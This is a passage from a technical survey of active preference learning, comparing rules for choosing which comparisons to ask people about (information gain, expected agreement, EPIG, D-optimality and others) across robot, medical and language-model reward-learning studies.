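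The experiment can't support a firm ranking of the rules. These are averages of only three runs, and some depend heavily on one of them. In the medium maze, an alternative average that gives the middle run more weight shrinks disagreement's advantage over random questions from 14.8 points to 0.8. On the kitchen tasks, it reverses the order of the two active rules, with disagreement at 138.5 and information gain at 102.8. The training algorithm also mattered. Ensembles worked better than dropout with advantage-weighted regression, but worse with conservative Q-learning, another common algorithm.

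Whether the simulated person made mistakes may help explain why Shin and colleagues favoured disagreement and Zhou and Bıyık favoured information gain. Disagreement depends only on which trajectory each network scores higher. If a share p of the networks score trajectory A higher, disagreement is p(1 − p), however small the differences in score. Suppose that half the networks give A a 51% chance of being chosen and half give it 49%. Disagreement is at its maximum, but the information gain is only 0.0003 bits, because a person with either reward would answer almost at random. Shin and colleagues' simulated person never made a mistake, so asking about near ties did no harm, whereas Zhou and Bıyık's made mistakes, most often on near ties.

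Shin and colleagues also ran a pilot study with six people, who taught the program a goal in the medium maze. Each person answered 100 random questions, and the program then chose from these as if the answers were still unknown. Disagreement again did best, scoring 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. So people's answers can produce good behaviour in this setting, although the study was small and the task was easy.

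### The comparison nobody has made

The table lists the main comparisons, with the yardstick that each one used.

| Method | Task | Yardstick | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected agreement (Ellis and colleagues) | Synthetic, 15 features | Log-likelihood, ρ-projection distance | Information gain | Better on both |
| Expected agreement (Ellis and colleagues) | Feeding, Sawyer to Jaco | Log-likelihood, EPIC and ρ-projection distances | Information gain | Better on all three |
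| Maximum regret (Wilde and colleagues) | Simulated driving and navigation | Regret | Entropy-based rules | Better for the same number of questions |
| IDRL (Lindner and colleagues) | Simulated control tasks | Return of the final policy | Rules that learn the whole reward | As good or better with fewer questions |
| Information gain with PreferenceEKF (Zhou and Bıyık) | 12 D4RL tasks | Log-likelihood | Random questions | 0.01 better, not significant |
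| PreferenceEKF (Zhou and Bıyık) | 12 D4RL tasks | Return of the final policy | Four other beliefs | About equal |
| Disagreement, ensemble (Shin and colleagues) | Five D4RL tasks | Return of the final policy | Random questions | Better on four |
| Information gain, ensemble (Shin and colleagues) | Five D4RL tasks | Return of the final policy | Random questions | Better on three |

No row compares expected agreement with random questions or measures the return of a robot that used expected agreement. A direct test would run expected agreement, information gain, maximum regret and random questions on the same task, and measure regret in the target domain. Shin and colleagues' mazes would be suitable, because a robot there can't do well by copying the data. The program could ask its questions with the goal in one maze, and the researchers could test the robot with the goal in another, as long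 as the reward depends on features that both mazes share.

Ellis and colleagues left neural-network rewards for future work because their method needs samples from the belief, which are hard to draw for a large network. PreferenceEKF can draw such samples, so a program could combine the two methods.

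## Whether the saving comes from equivalence or from knowing the target domain

In all three experiments, Ellis and colleagues asked the questions in one domain and tested the learned reward in another. The log-likelihood and ρ-projection versions of the new rule used test pairs or trajectories meant to represent the second domain, but information gain had no such data.

The new rule may have saved questions by treating behaviourally equivalent rewards as the same, or simply by using information about where the reward would be used. The researchers' comments on the results point towards the second explanation. For example, they conclude from the feeding task that taking the deployment environment into account is essential for more complex problems, which could be true whether or not equivalent rewards are treated as the same.

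Separating the two explanations takes four rules:

| What the rule tries to learn | Without target data | With target data |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever predicts answers | Information gain | Information gain about answers in the target domain |
| Whatever f measures | Expected agreement, with test pairs from the source domain | Expected agreement, with test pairs from the target domain |

Ellis and colleagues compared only the top-left rule with the bottom-right one, so they changed two things at once.

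### Information gain about answers in the target domain

The rule in the top-right corner is older than preference-based robotics. MacKay (1992), in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, described three rules for choosing data, each based on gaining information about a different thing. One measured the average information gained about predictions at a fixed set of points. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, developed a version for points drawn at random from a target distribution. They call it *expected predictive information gain* (EPIG), which is unrelated to the EPIC distance.

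For comparisons, let Q be a candidate query with answer q, and let Q* be a random pair from the target domain with answer q*. The score is

EPIG(Q) = E_Q*[ H(q*) − E_q H(q* | q) ]

This is how much the answer to Q is expected to reduce the program's uncertainty about how the person would answer Q*. An equivalent form is easier to compute:

EPIG(Q) = E_Q* Σ P(q, q*) log₂[ P(q, q*) / (P(q) P(q*)) ]

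Here P(q, q*) is the average of P(q | w) P(q* | w) over the belief, so the program can use the same sample of weight vectors for every candidate. The person never has to answer Q*, so the designer needs trajectories from the target domain but no judgments of them. This is useful when the target texts are scientific articles that few people can assess.

In the example with four rewards, where the house has no laptop, every target pair depends on the height of the cup. Suppose the person's answers about height are 80% reliable. The answer to a height question then matches the answer to a target pair with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, which gives an EPIG of 0.10 bits. The laptop question has an EPIG of 0. A program using EPIG would therefore ask about height, as a program using expected agreement does, but it wouldn't need an alignment metric.

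EPIG is zero exactly when no answer to the query would change the target prediction, as *When, Where, How* (2026) notes in applying the idea to models of tabular data. EPIG therefore has a built-in equivalence, since it ignores any difference between rewards that doesn't affect answers in the target domain, but it doesn't let the designer choose f. If expected agreement beat EPIG on the same target pairs, the improvement would come from that choice, whereas a tie would mean that the target data was enough without it. Testing the bottom-left rule would show whether equivalence helps without target data.

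### Where EPIG and expected agreement part

EPIG measures how predictable an answer is, while expected agreement can also measure how much a mistake matters. Suppose half the target pairs depend on height and differ in return by 5, and the other half depend on distance to the laptop and differ in return by 50. One question reveals the preferred height with 90% reliability, and another reveals the preferred distance with 80% reliability.

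| Question | EPIG | Fall in expected disagreement, log-likelihood f |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.26 bits | 1.6 |
| Laptop | 0.14 bits | 9.0 |

A person's answer is already almost certain at a gap of 5, so a gap of 50 adds practically nothing to EPIG, whereas the log-likelihood f penalises a disagreement about the laptop ten times as heavily. Expected agreement can also use an f that doesn't concern answers, such as the EPIC distance.

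EPIG might do especially well on log-likelihood, one of the measures Ellis and colleagues used to judge their rule. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that EPIG equals, up to a constant, the expected log-probability of a target answer under the updated belief, which is close to that measure.

EPIG is also greedy, so it assigns no value to a question that is useful only in combination with a later one. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) points out that, in a Gaussian process, EPIG also leaves out the benefit of learning the settings that control how the model generalises from one point to another.

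### Evidence from classification

Bickford Smith and colleagues tested EPIG on classification, where the program asks for an item's category instead of a comparison. On a simple problem with 100,000 candidate items, choosing items by information gain about the parameters did far worse than choosing at random, because it kept picking extreme items that had little to do with the test. EPIG didn't have this problem. Ellis and colleagues' tests had no random baseline, and this result makes that omission matter more.

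In another test, a neural network had to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but its pool contained all ten digits. EPIG had its clearest advantage here. It also did well when the researchers withheld the target distribution and drew the target images from the pool. Knowing the target distribution therefore can't explain all of EPIG's success with neural networks.

The result may not carry over to linear rewards. Bickford Smith and colleagues say parameters and predictions are tightly coupled in linear models, so learning the parameters usually improves predictions everywhere. Ellis and colleagues used linear rewards in two of their three experiments, including the synthetic experiment, where all 15 weights mattered in the target domain. Target data seem the more likely explanation for the saving there, though only the missing comparisons could settle it.

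### A test on preferences

Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026) tested EPIG on comparisons in *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*. A doctor sees two possible outcomes for a patient with Parkinson's disease, each described by 13 symptom scores, and says which is better. The program uses the answers to estimate, for patients with given characteristics, how often the outcome under the first of two drugs would be preferable to the outcome under the second. It recommends the first drug if the share is above half.

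Giordani and colleagues compared four rules for choosing questions. All four used the same Gaussian process model and started with the same 20 random comparisons. EPIG and a new rule used the same target pairs, each containing one outcome under each drug. EPIG selected questions for their information about the answer to each target pair, while the new rule selected them for their information about the share. The table gives the mean squared error in the estimated share, multiplied by 1,000, after 80 comparisons.

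| Rule | Drugs almost identical | Mild difference | Strong difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 2.9 | 10.6 | 24.3 |
| Information gain about the preference model | 1.3 | 8.7 | 18.3 |
| EPIG | 1.1 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Information gain about the share | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

When the drugs differed, EPIG's target pairs helped, and aiming at the share helped further. Aiming at the share treats more rewards as equivalent. Suppose an unknown weight makes the first drug's outcome better in one pair and worse in another, so that the share stays the same whatever the weight is. EPIG still scores a question higher for revealing the weight, even though the weight doesn't affect the choice of drug.

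When the drugs differed mildly, the coarser aim mattered most early on. After 40 comparisons, EPIG's error was 11.7, hardly better than the 13.2 for information gain about the preference model, while the new rule's was 6.3. After 150 comparisons, the error was 0.4 for EPIG, 1.7 for information gain about the preference model and 0.3 for the new rule, so by then nearly all the benefit came from the target pairs.

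This experiment comes closest to testing the two explanations, and it gives some support to both. But the doctor was simulated, and the main measure was the quantity the new rule targets. The new rule also had the lowest regret, about a third of EPIG's after 80 comparisons when the difference was mild. Giordani and colleagues did not test expected agreement, and an alignment metric might help more or less than the share did.

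They also warn that concentrating questions on the target population may make the learned preferences less accurate for groups that are rare in it.

### When the forecast is wrong

The designer of the coffee robot faces the same risk. Suppose two programs each ask three questions before the robot moves into the house without a laptop. One uses expected agreement and asks only about height. The other uses information gain and asks about the laptop once and height twice. If somebody then buys a laptop, only the second program will have asked about it.

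| Pairs that differ only in | Ranked correctly after three height questions | Ranked correctly after one laptop and two height questions |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 90% | 80% |
| Distance to the laptop | 50% | 95% |

The program that never asked about the laptop is at chance when it ranks pairs that depend on the laptop. It does better overall only if these make up less than about 18% of the pairs.

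If the program has kept its belief, one question about the laptop brings its accuracy to 95%. But if the designer has replaced the belief with its average, the weight is zero, as if the person didn't care about laptops. The person may also no longer be available to answer questions.

Information gain isn't a complete safeguard either, because the answers give information only about features that vary in the source domain. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) makes this point about choosing which recorded behaviour to label. If the recorded behaviour doesn't cover a feature direction that the best policy uses, no labelling strategy can recover that direction.

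### Small errors that an optimiser finds

A designer can correctly predict which kitchen the robot will work in and still choose the wrong trajectories to test. Suppose there are 1,000 possible trajectories and the learned reward is exactly right about 999 of them. The best of those has a true return of 9. The remaining trajectory spills the coffee and has a true return of 0, but the learned reward gives it 10. The average error is 0.01 and the learned reward ranks at least 99.8% of pairs correctly, but a robot that picks the trajectory with the highest learned return will always spill the coffee.

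The average is small because it counts every trajectory equally, but the robot picks the one with the highest score, which may be an overestimate. Searching more trajectories makes it more likely to choose an overestimated one. If it picks the best of N random trajectories, the chance that the spill is among them is 1% for N = 10, 10% for N = 100 and 63% for N = 1,000.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied the same problem in language models that generate N responses and keep the one with the highest learned reward. On a set of maths problems, accuracy first rose with N and then fell. They also proved that a small average error can't rule out a large regret. For any method of choosing a response, there is a case where the regret is at least

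¼ √(C ε²)

Here ε² is the average squared error of the learned reward on the model's ordinary responses. C is the *coverage coefficient*, which is large when the model rarely produces the good responses. If a good response appears once in 10,000 responses, C is 10,000. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a typical error ε of 0.01, the regret can be at least 0.25, or 25 times ε.

An f that averages over random pairs has the same weakness. The ρ-projection gives more weight to trajectories with high returns, so it would be more sensitive to the spill, but only if the designer's list includes the spill. A list of 100 trajectories chosen at random from the 1,000 leaves it out 90% of the time.

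One remedy is *pessimism*, which means marking down behaviour whose reward is uncertain. According to *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), a program that simply maximises the learned reward needs data on every action that some candidate reward would rank first, while a pessimistic program needs good data only on the policy it is trying to match. Another remedy is to add the best trajectory for each sampled reward to the test pairs. Expected agreement would then count the errors an optimiser is likely to find, but the program would have to do the planning that Ellis and colleagues wanted to avoid.

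The EPIC distance comes with a bound on regret. Gleave and colleagues prove that acting on the learned reward loses at most

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward, and K depends on the coverage distribution. If that distribution is uniform, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. With ten states, four actions and γ = 0.9, a distance of 0.01 gives a bound of 640‖R‖. No policy in such a problem can lose more than 400‖R‖, so the bound says nothing until the distance is below about 0.006.

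*STARC* argues that regret should be measured as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies, rather than as an absolute amount, because a loss of 1 is trivial if that difference is 1,000 and total if it is 1. The paper includes a proof that the EPIC distance does not bound regret measured this way.

### Which equivalences survive new dynamics

The target domain may also respond differently to the robot's actions. Whether two rewards remain equivalent then depends on what they had in common.

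| What the rewards share in the source domain | After the dynamics change |
|---|---|
| Everything except potential shaping and positive scaling | They still have the same best policies, if γ is unchanged |
| Ranking of all trajectories | They can favour different actions if outcomes depend on chance |
| Best trajectory | They can disagree if that trajectory is no longer possible |
| Average reward of each action | They can disagree by any amount |

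The last row is the most dangerous. Skalse and colleagues found this ambiguity in demonstrations, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has the same result.

Comparisons of trajectories avoid this ambiguity, but a poorly chosen f can bring it back. Suppose two rewards give an action the same average but disagree about how bad a spill is. If f compares only the average returns of policies in the source domain, the program treats the two rewards as the same and gains nothing from asking about spills. A designer who expects the dynamics to change should therefore choose an equivalence from the top row, such as the one EPIC uses.

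### Allowing for several target domains

Defenders of expected agreement can reply that the designer doesn't have to bet on one forecast. If each possible target domain d has probability P(d) and its own alignment metric f_d, the program can use

f = Σ P(d) f_d

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the house will have a laptop, and that half the pairs in such a house depend only on the laptop. The program again chooses questions to reduce the share of pairs that two draws from the belief rank differently. Its first height question reduces this share by 0.16 on average and its second by 0.08, compared with 0.04 for a laptop question. After two height answers that agree, a third height question would reduce it by only 0.01, so the program asks about the laptop instead.

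If the laptop never arrives, the program has wasted one question, and with ten features that might matter, it could waste ten. The more domains the designer allows for, the closer the program comes to learning everything, which expected agreement was meant to avoid. Still, it asks about the most likely needs first, whereas a program using information gain would start with the laptop, however unlikely it was. Ellis and colleagues used one target domain in each experiment, so they didn't measure how many questions are wasted when several domains are possible.

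Averaging protects only against changes that the designer has thought of. A designer could include some pairs from the source domain as a rough substitute for the changes they haven't thought of. EPIG's good results with targets drawn from the pool make this plausible, at least for neural networks.

### When the answer model is wrong

All these rules rely on the program's model of how people answer. MacKay warned in 1992 that his criteria assumed the correct hypothesis was among those under consideration, and that this might be their main weakness. *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning* (2024) explains that in active learning the program uses its model to decide what to ask as well as to make predictions, so a bad model can harm both.

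Suppose a program learns one reward from a crowd in which half the people want the cup carried high and half want it low. It assumes that each answer is 80% reliable, so each answer multiplies the odds by 4 in favour of high or low. A split of 52 to 48 gives odds of 4⁴, or 256 to 1. In about three cases out of four, the program ends up more than 99% sure after 100 answers that everyone wants the cup high, or that everyone wants it low.

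Expected agreement is then close to its maximum, entropy is close to zero and EPIG is low, although half the crowd disagrees. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* acknowledges that its method is designed mainly for a single person, and Giordani and colleagues' program also models one average doctor.

Ellis and colleagues call their assumption about answers mild, but their simulations couldn't test it because the simulated people's answers followed the same kind of formula that the program used to model them.

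A designer can catch some errors by asking a few random questions and not using the answers to update the program's belief. In the crowd example, the program would predict that about 80% of the answers favour one side, but only half would. This check can miss an error that matters only in the target domain. Suppose that in the source domain the higher motions are also slower, and the person cares only about speed. If the program has no feature for speed, it will infer that the person likes the cup high, and its predictions in the source domain will be right. The error appears when the robot must choose between a high, fast motion and a low, slow one. To find it beforehand, the designer would need answers from the target domain, which may be too expensive or dangerous to collect.

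## How the methods compare on language tasks

Ellis and colleagues also tested expected agreement on text, to see whether easy comparisons on one subject could replace hard ones on another.

### From veterinary advice to philosophy

The researchers used Reddit comments from the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset. Each question compared two comments on the same post in r/askvet, where people ask about sick animals. The researchers then tested the learned reward on comments in r/askphilosophy.

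The reward was a weighted sum of features from five text classifiers (for emotion, hate, irony, offensive language and sentiment), five readability formulas, and a score for how relevant the comment was to the post. The researchers generated 50 random sets of weights to represent different views of good writing, and simulated the answers.

The log-likelihood and ρ-projection versions of expected agreement both beat information gain on both the log-likelihood and ρ-projection measures. The researchers had expected each version to do best on its own measure, as in their synthetic test, but the log-likelihood version did best on both. They suspect the greedy rule caused this, because the log-likelihood version was not yet ahead on the ρ-projection measure after the first few questions. They also suggest that some alignment metrics may suit some domains better than others. Either way, a designer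 can't assume that the best f for choosing questions is the measure they want to improve.

This experiment is very different from training a language model. The comments were real, but random sets of weights stood in for people's views of good writing, and such a set could easily favour hateful comments that are hard to read. None of the features measures the quality of the philosophy. Nobody used the learned reward to train a model, and the researchers again left out random questions. One advantage over the synthetic test is that the researchers didn't construct the differences between the two forums themselves.

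### Uncertainty about a large reward model

Information gain and expected agreement both require sampling rewards from the belief, which is hard for a large network. A reward model for text usually starts as a language model with billions of parameters, and even a Gaussian belief about 2 billion parameters would need a covariance matrix with 4 × 10¹⁸ entries. On robot tasks, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* avoids this problem by keeping the belief in a small subspace. Researchers who work with text mostly use simpler substitutes.

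One substitute is to treat everything before the network's last layer as fixed when choosing questions. The reward is then a weighted sum again, with the output of the second-to-last layer as its features. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use this approach. For each pair of texts, let d be the difference between their features and p the predicted probability that the person picks the first. The *Fisher information* of a set of pairs is

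F = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

The inverse of F approximates the covariance of the belief about the last layer's weights, so a larger F means a narrower belief. Each pair adds information only along its own direction d.

The formula gives higher scores to pairs that differ a lot, but not too much. Moving the texts further apart increases d but makes the answer more predictable, which lowers p(1 − p) from 0.25 for a coin toss to 0.05 for an answer that is 95% certain. Along a single direction, the product is largest when the gap in reward is about 2.4, where the person picks the better text 92% of the time. Shen and colleagues compare a pair with a wider gap to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

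The other common substitute is an ensemble of networks. In an early test, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found that choosing questions with an ensemble did no better than choosing them at random (*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, 2022). The ensemble's estimate of its uncertainty was only weakly correlated with its errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they had all started from the same pretrained language model.

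Two years later, Dwaracherla and colleagues had more success in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. They represented uncertainty with an *epistemic neural network*, which is designed to produce many plausible predictions instead of one, and needed far fewer questions to reach a given level of performance. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) use a version of this idea that is a kind of ensemble, with several small networks on top of one frozen language model. The average of their outputs is the estimated reward of a text, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty. Gleave and Irving's worry still applies to this design. If the frozen model fails to represent some quality of a text, none of the small networks can take it into account, and their estimates may be wrong but close together, which makes the measured uncertainty low.

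### Choosing many questions at once

A robot can wait for an answer before choosing its next question, but developers of language models usually send questions to annotators in batches because retraining after every answer would take too long. For example, Zhao and Jun (2026) use batches of 50 in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*.

If the program takes the 50 questions with the highest individual scores, many of them may cover nearly the same thing. *D-optimality*, a rule from the statistics of experimental design, avoids this by maximising the determinant of F for the whole batch. Suppose the belief about two weights starts with a precision of 1 for each, and each answer adds 1 to the precision of the weight it concerns.

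| Two questions about | Precisions afterwards | Determinant | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same weight | 3 and 1 | 3 | 0.79 bits |
| different weights | 2 and 2 | 4 | 1.00 bit |

The fall in entropy is half the base-2 logarithm of the determinant. For a Gaussian belief, D-optimality is therefore information gain applied to a batch, provided that F includes the earlier answers. Shen and colleagues point out this connection and recommend D-optimality over a related rule, G-optimality, partly because G-optimality requires the designer to specify which texts the model will have to score. Expected agreement uses this information to avoid irrelevant questions.

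Finding the exact best batch is infeasible because there are more than 10¹³⁵ ways to pick 50 pairs out of 10,000. Shen and colleagues instead start with every pair in the pool, estimate how much removing each one would lower the score, and keep the pairs with the largest effect. This is fast, but it can select two identical pairs because they have the same effect.

One study compared eight selection rules on two datasets, using three language models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. Two rules from classical experimental design, applied to the reward model's last layer, performed best and most consistently. Labelling also became more efficient when a pair could contain answers to different prompts. One likely reason is that this gives many more pairs to choose from. With 1,000 prompts and two answers to each, only 1,000 pairs share a prompt, out of almost 2 million pairs in total.

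Comparing responses to different prompts also reveals the constant added to each prompt's rewards, which makes no difference to the trained model. Information gain counts this toward a question's value, whereas expected agreement wouldn't if the two responses in each test pair always answered the same prompt. People may also find it hard to say whether a good poem is better than a good answer about tax.

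Variety among prompts matters too. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo et al., 2024) presents BAL-PM, a method that favours questions about which the preference model is uncertain but also tries to spread them over many kinds of prompt. Melo and colleagues reported that BAL-PM needed 33% to 68% fewer labels on two datasets of human preferences.

### Learning only which text wins

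Zhao and Jun come close to an equivalence target for a neural reward model, although they don't describe it that way. Their program must predict the better text in every pair in a pool. Any weights that pick all the right winners are acceptable, however far they are from the true weights. Two rewards are therefore equivalent if they rank the texts in each pair the same way.

Like Ellis and colleagues, they reject finding the best answer as the goal, because they think a reward model should also rank the other answers correctly.

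Their greedy rule uses the estimated gap in reward between two texts and a margin of error around that estimate. The score of a pair is the margin of error minus the size of the estimated gap. Here are two examples:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Plausible range | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 |
| Second | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 |

A rule that picks the pair with the least certain gap would choose the first pair, because its margin of error is larger. But that pair's whole range is above zero, so it is already clear which text wins, and Zhao and Jun's rule chooses the second pair instead.

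The saving can be large. They describe a problem with d separate weights, where each pair depends on one weight and all the gaps are 1 except for a small one, ε. Always asking about the least certain gap takes roughly d/ε² answers, while their method takes roughly d + 1/ε². With 100 weights and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 answers compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The same example shows a weakness in the target. When the gap is 0.1, a person picks the better text only 52.5% of the time, so the majority would need about 1,100 answers to be right with 95% probability. Yet choosing the wrong text would lower the reward by only 0.1. Zhao and Jun's program counts every wrong winner equally, so it keeps asking about near ties. Expected agreement with the log-likelihood f weights each disagreement by the size of the gap, so such a pair would matter much less.

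In their main experiment, Zhao and Jun trained a single linear layer on top of a frozen Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. They used pairs of chatbot responses from a public Anthropic dataset, labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared their greedy rule with random selection and four active rules, averaging results over 50 runs. Training on the pairs their rule selected consistently gave more accurate predictions of held-out preferences than the other methods did. D-optimality did well early but then improved slowly. Another rule, which always picked the pair with the smallest estimated gap, started slowly and eventually caught up with theirs.

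They also tested whether the learned rewards could choose good answers. For each of 1,000 new prompts, a language model wrote eight answers, the learned reward picked one, and two larger reward models scored the choice. On average, their rule led to better choices than each of the five alternatives, although some of the differences were too small to be sure of. The advantage over D-optimality was one of the smaller differences.

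This result doesn't isolate the benefit of an equivalence target, because Zhao and Jun's rule differs from D-optimality both in its target and in making more use of the answers. Zhao and Jun attribute D-optimality's slow progress to its failure to use the answers. The questions and test pairs also came from the same dataset, so the experiment doesn't test a change of domain.

### Questions as training examples

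Melikidze and colleagues tested a wider range of rules, including some with a different purpose. For each prompt, 30 language models from 12 families generated an answer, making 435 possible pairs. The program picked one pair, and a large language model, the *judge*, chose the better answer in place of a person. The researchers then trained reward models and language models on the labelled pairs.

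One of the rules was *double Thompson sampling*, which Dwaracherla and colleagues had also used. Like the PSPL algorithm for robots, it is designed to find the best answer. It draws two rewards from the belief and compares the answers that score highest under each. Another rule, InfoMax, picked the pair whose outcome was most uncertain.

The researchers' own two rules favour pairs with a large gap in quality instead. DRTS draws two rewards, then pairs the best answer under one with the worst under the other. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one answer could plausibly beat the other by the most. Suppose three answers have estimated rewards of 9, 8.5 and 2, with little uncertainty. Double Thompson sampling tends to compare the first two, while DRTS usually compares the first with the last.

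The answer to the second comparison would provide almost no information, at most about 0.01 bits, because the program already assigns the result a probability of 99.9%. But the pair is also a training example. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes a language model more likely to write the preferred text and less likely to write the rejected one, and a clear difference in quality between them shows what to change. Melikidze and colleagues build on the *delta learning hypothesis*, according to which this difference matters more than how good either text is.

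Their two rules consistently did better than the fixed procedures and the older active rules. The resulting datasets gave comparable or better results with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data that earlier procedures needed. This is one of the largest savings reported for language models, but it isn't evidence for information gain or expected agreement, because both would avoid a question with a predictable answer.

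The program may not need to ask anyone at all. One of the fixed procedures, DeltaQwen, collects no labels. It pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a related 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. Melikidze and colleagues found that this worked well only for DPO. The choice of pair and the label both mattered more for training a separate reward model.

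### When random selection does as well

Other researchers have argued that random selection can be very wasteful. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) describes a constructed case in which a program that picks prompts uniformly at random is left with a constant loss. Something similar could happen if an important kind of request makes up one prompt in 10,000, because 1,000 random prompts would miss it about 90% of the time.

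On ordinary datasets, random selection is much harder to beat. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares it with an active rule called APL, using the same number of labels for both. The experiments use *online* DPO, where the model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge labels some of the pairs, the model trains on them, and the cycle repeats. APL first keeps the prompts where the model is most uncertain what to write, then picks the pairs of answers with the largest gap in the reward implied by the model's own probabilities.

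The researchers trained models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on two public datasets. They measured the *win rate*, which is how often the judge preferred the trained model's answer to the answer the model gave before this training. They also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, to check whether the model had lost other abilities. The table gives some of their results for models trained to be harmless, averaged over three runs.

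| Judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, APL | Change in accuracy, random | Change in accuracy, APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 72.7% | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
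| Skywork | Gemma-2B | 73.6% | 72.7% | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |

With the two stronger judges, GPT-5-mini and Skywork, APL had the higher win rate in only one row, by less than a percentage point. APL preserved slightly more accuracy with GPT-5-mini, so neither method was better on both measures.

APL's lead in the last row mostly reflects the failure of some random runs. In one example with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, the model's answers shrank from about 206 characters to nothing. By the 500th step, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%, perhaps because empty answers are at least harmless. The results of the random runs varied enormously in this setting, and Oh and colleagues think APL helps mainly by preventing such collapses in fragile models. They say it never brought a meaningful gain in win rate. That is a strong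 claim given the 21-point difference between the averages, but three runs with this much variation can't settle the matter, and a judge that rewards empty answers isn't a reliable measure.

APL also took about 20 times as long, at 181 seconds per cycle compared with 9. If a graphics processor costs $3 an hour, the extra time costs about 14 cents per cycle. That is poor value when the labels come from a cheap automatic judge, but it is far less than a doctor would charge to compare two answers.

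### Why the results differ

Oh and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. The first is that a pretrained model already has most of what it needs, so it requires little correction. The second is that the model has just written all the answers, so even a random pair contains mistakes that it makes. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't test either one separately.

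The result also depends on the active rule that Oh and colleagues tested, APL. It looks for uncertain prompts but then chooses the pair with the largest predicted gap, and a person's answer about that pair is unlikely to be very informative. So the experiment is evidence against one popular active rule, not against information gain or expected agreement. Oh and colleagues partly acknowledge this by listing the single active rule as a limitation.

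More surprisingly, large gaps helped Melikidze and colleagues a lot but Oh and colleagues only a little. The pool of answers may explain this. Thirty models of very different sizes produce both excellent and terrible answers, so a rule can find pairs with much wider gaps than a random pair would have. Several answers from one model are more alike, which gives the rule less to choose from. The difference may also come from how quality was estimated, since Melikidze and colleagues trained a separate ensemble to do this, while APL used the probabilities of the model it was training. An experiment that changed only the pool would help to separate these explanations.

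Noise can also erase the advantage. *ActiveDPO* (2025) notes that on very noisy datasets, different active methods should perform about equally well. If answers are right only 60% of the time, even the best question gives only about 0.03 bits of information. The same paper shows that different language models need different training data. Questions chosen for one model may therefore be less useful for its successor, while a random set is not tailored to any model.

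The table sorts the main comparisons by what each rule tries to learn.

| Study | Target of the rule | Reward model and data | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis and colleagues | Agreement on texts in the target domain | Weighted sum of text features, Reddit comments | Information gain | Better on both measures |
| Shen and colleagues | Parameters of the last layer | Networks using three language models, two datasets | Other selection rules | Best and most consistent |
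| Zhao and Jun | Predicted winner of every pair | Linear layer on Gemma 2, Anthropic's dataset | Random and four active rules | More accurate |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Pairs with a large gap in quality | Small networks on a frozen model, answers from 30 models | Fixed procedures and older active rules | As good or better with as little as one-sixth of the data |
| Oh and colleagues | Uncertain prompts, then large gaps | The trained model itself, two datasets | Random | No consistent gain, 20 times slower |

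None of these studies applies expected agreement to a neural network, although the last-layer approach would make it fairly simple. The program could draw 100 sets of last-layer weights from the Gaussian belief and take its test pairs from the texts the model will have to score. With 1,000 prompts and 435 pairs per prompt, scoring every candidate would take about 9 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in a few seconds at most.

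Choosing questions in batches would be harder with expected agreement, because it averages over every possible set of answers, and 50 questions have 2⁵⁰ such sets, or about 10¹⁵. Information gain can be computed with a determinant instead, but expected agreement has no equivalent shortcut for a general f. The program would have to sample some of the possible answers, or choose the questions one by one using predicted answers to the earlier ones.

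### Questions written by a language model

All the methods so far ask people to compare complete texts. When the aim is to learn what one person wants, a language model can instead write the question, which is literally query synthesis. Nadagouda and colleagues had to look for the real summaries closest to their ideal pair, but a language model can put almost any question into words.

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa et al., 2024) combines a language model with a Bayesian method. The language model suggests features that might matter, such as an article's length or subject. The Bayesian method maintains a probability distribution over how much weight the person gives each feature, and uses it to choose the comparison that would be most informative. The language model then phrases that comparison as an ordinary question. In studies with real users, the combination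 worked better than either one alone.

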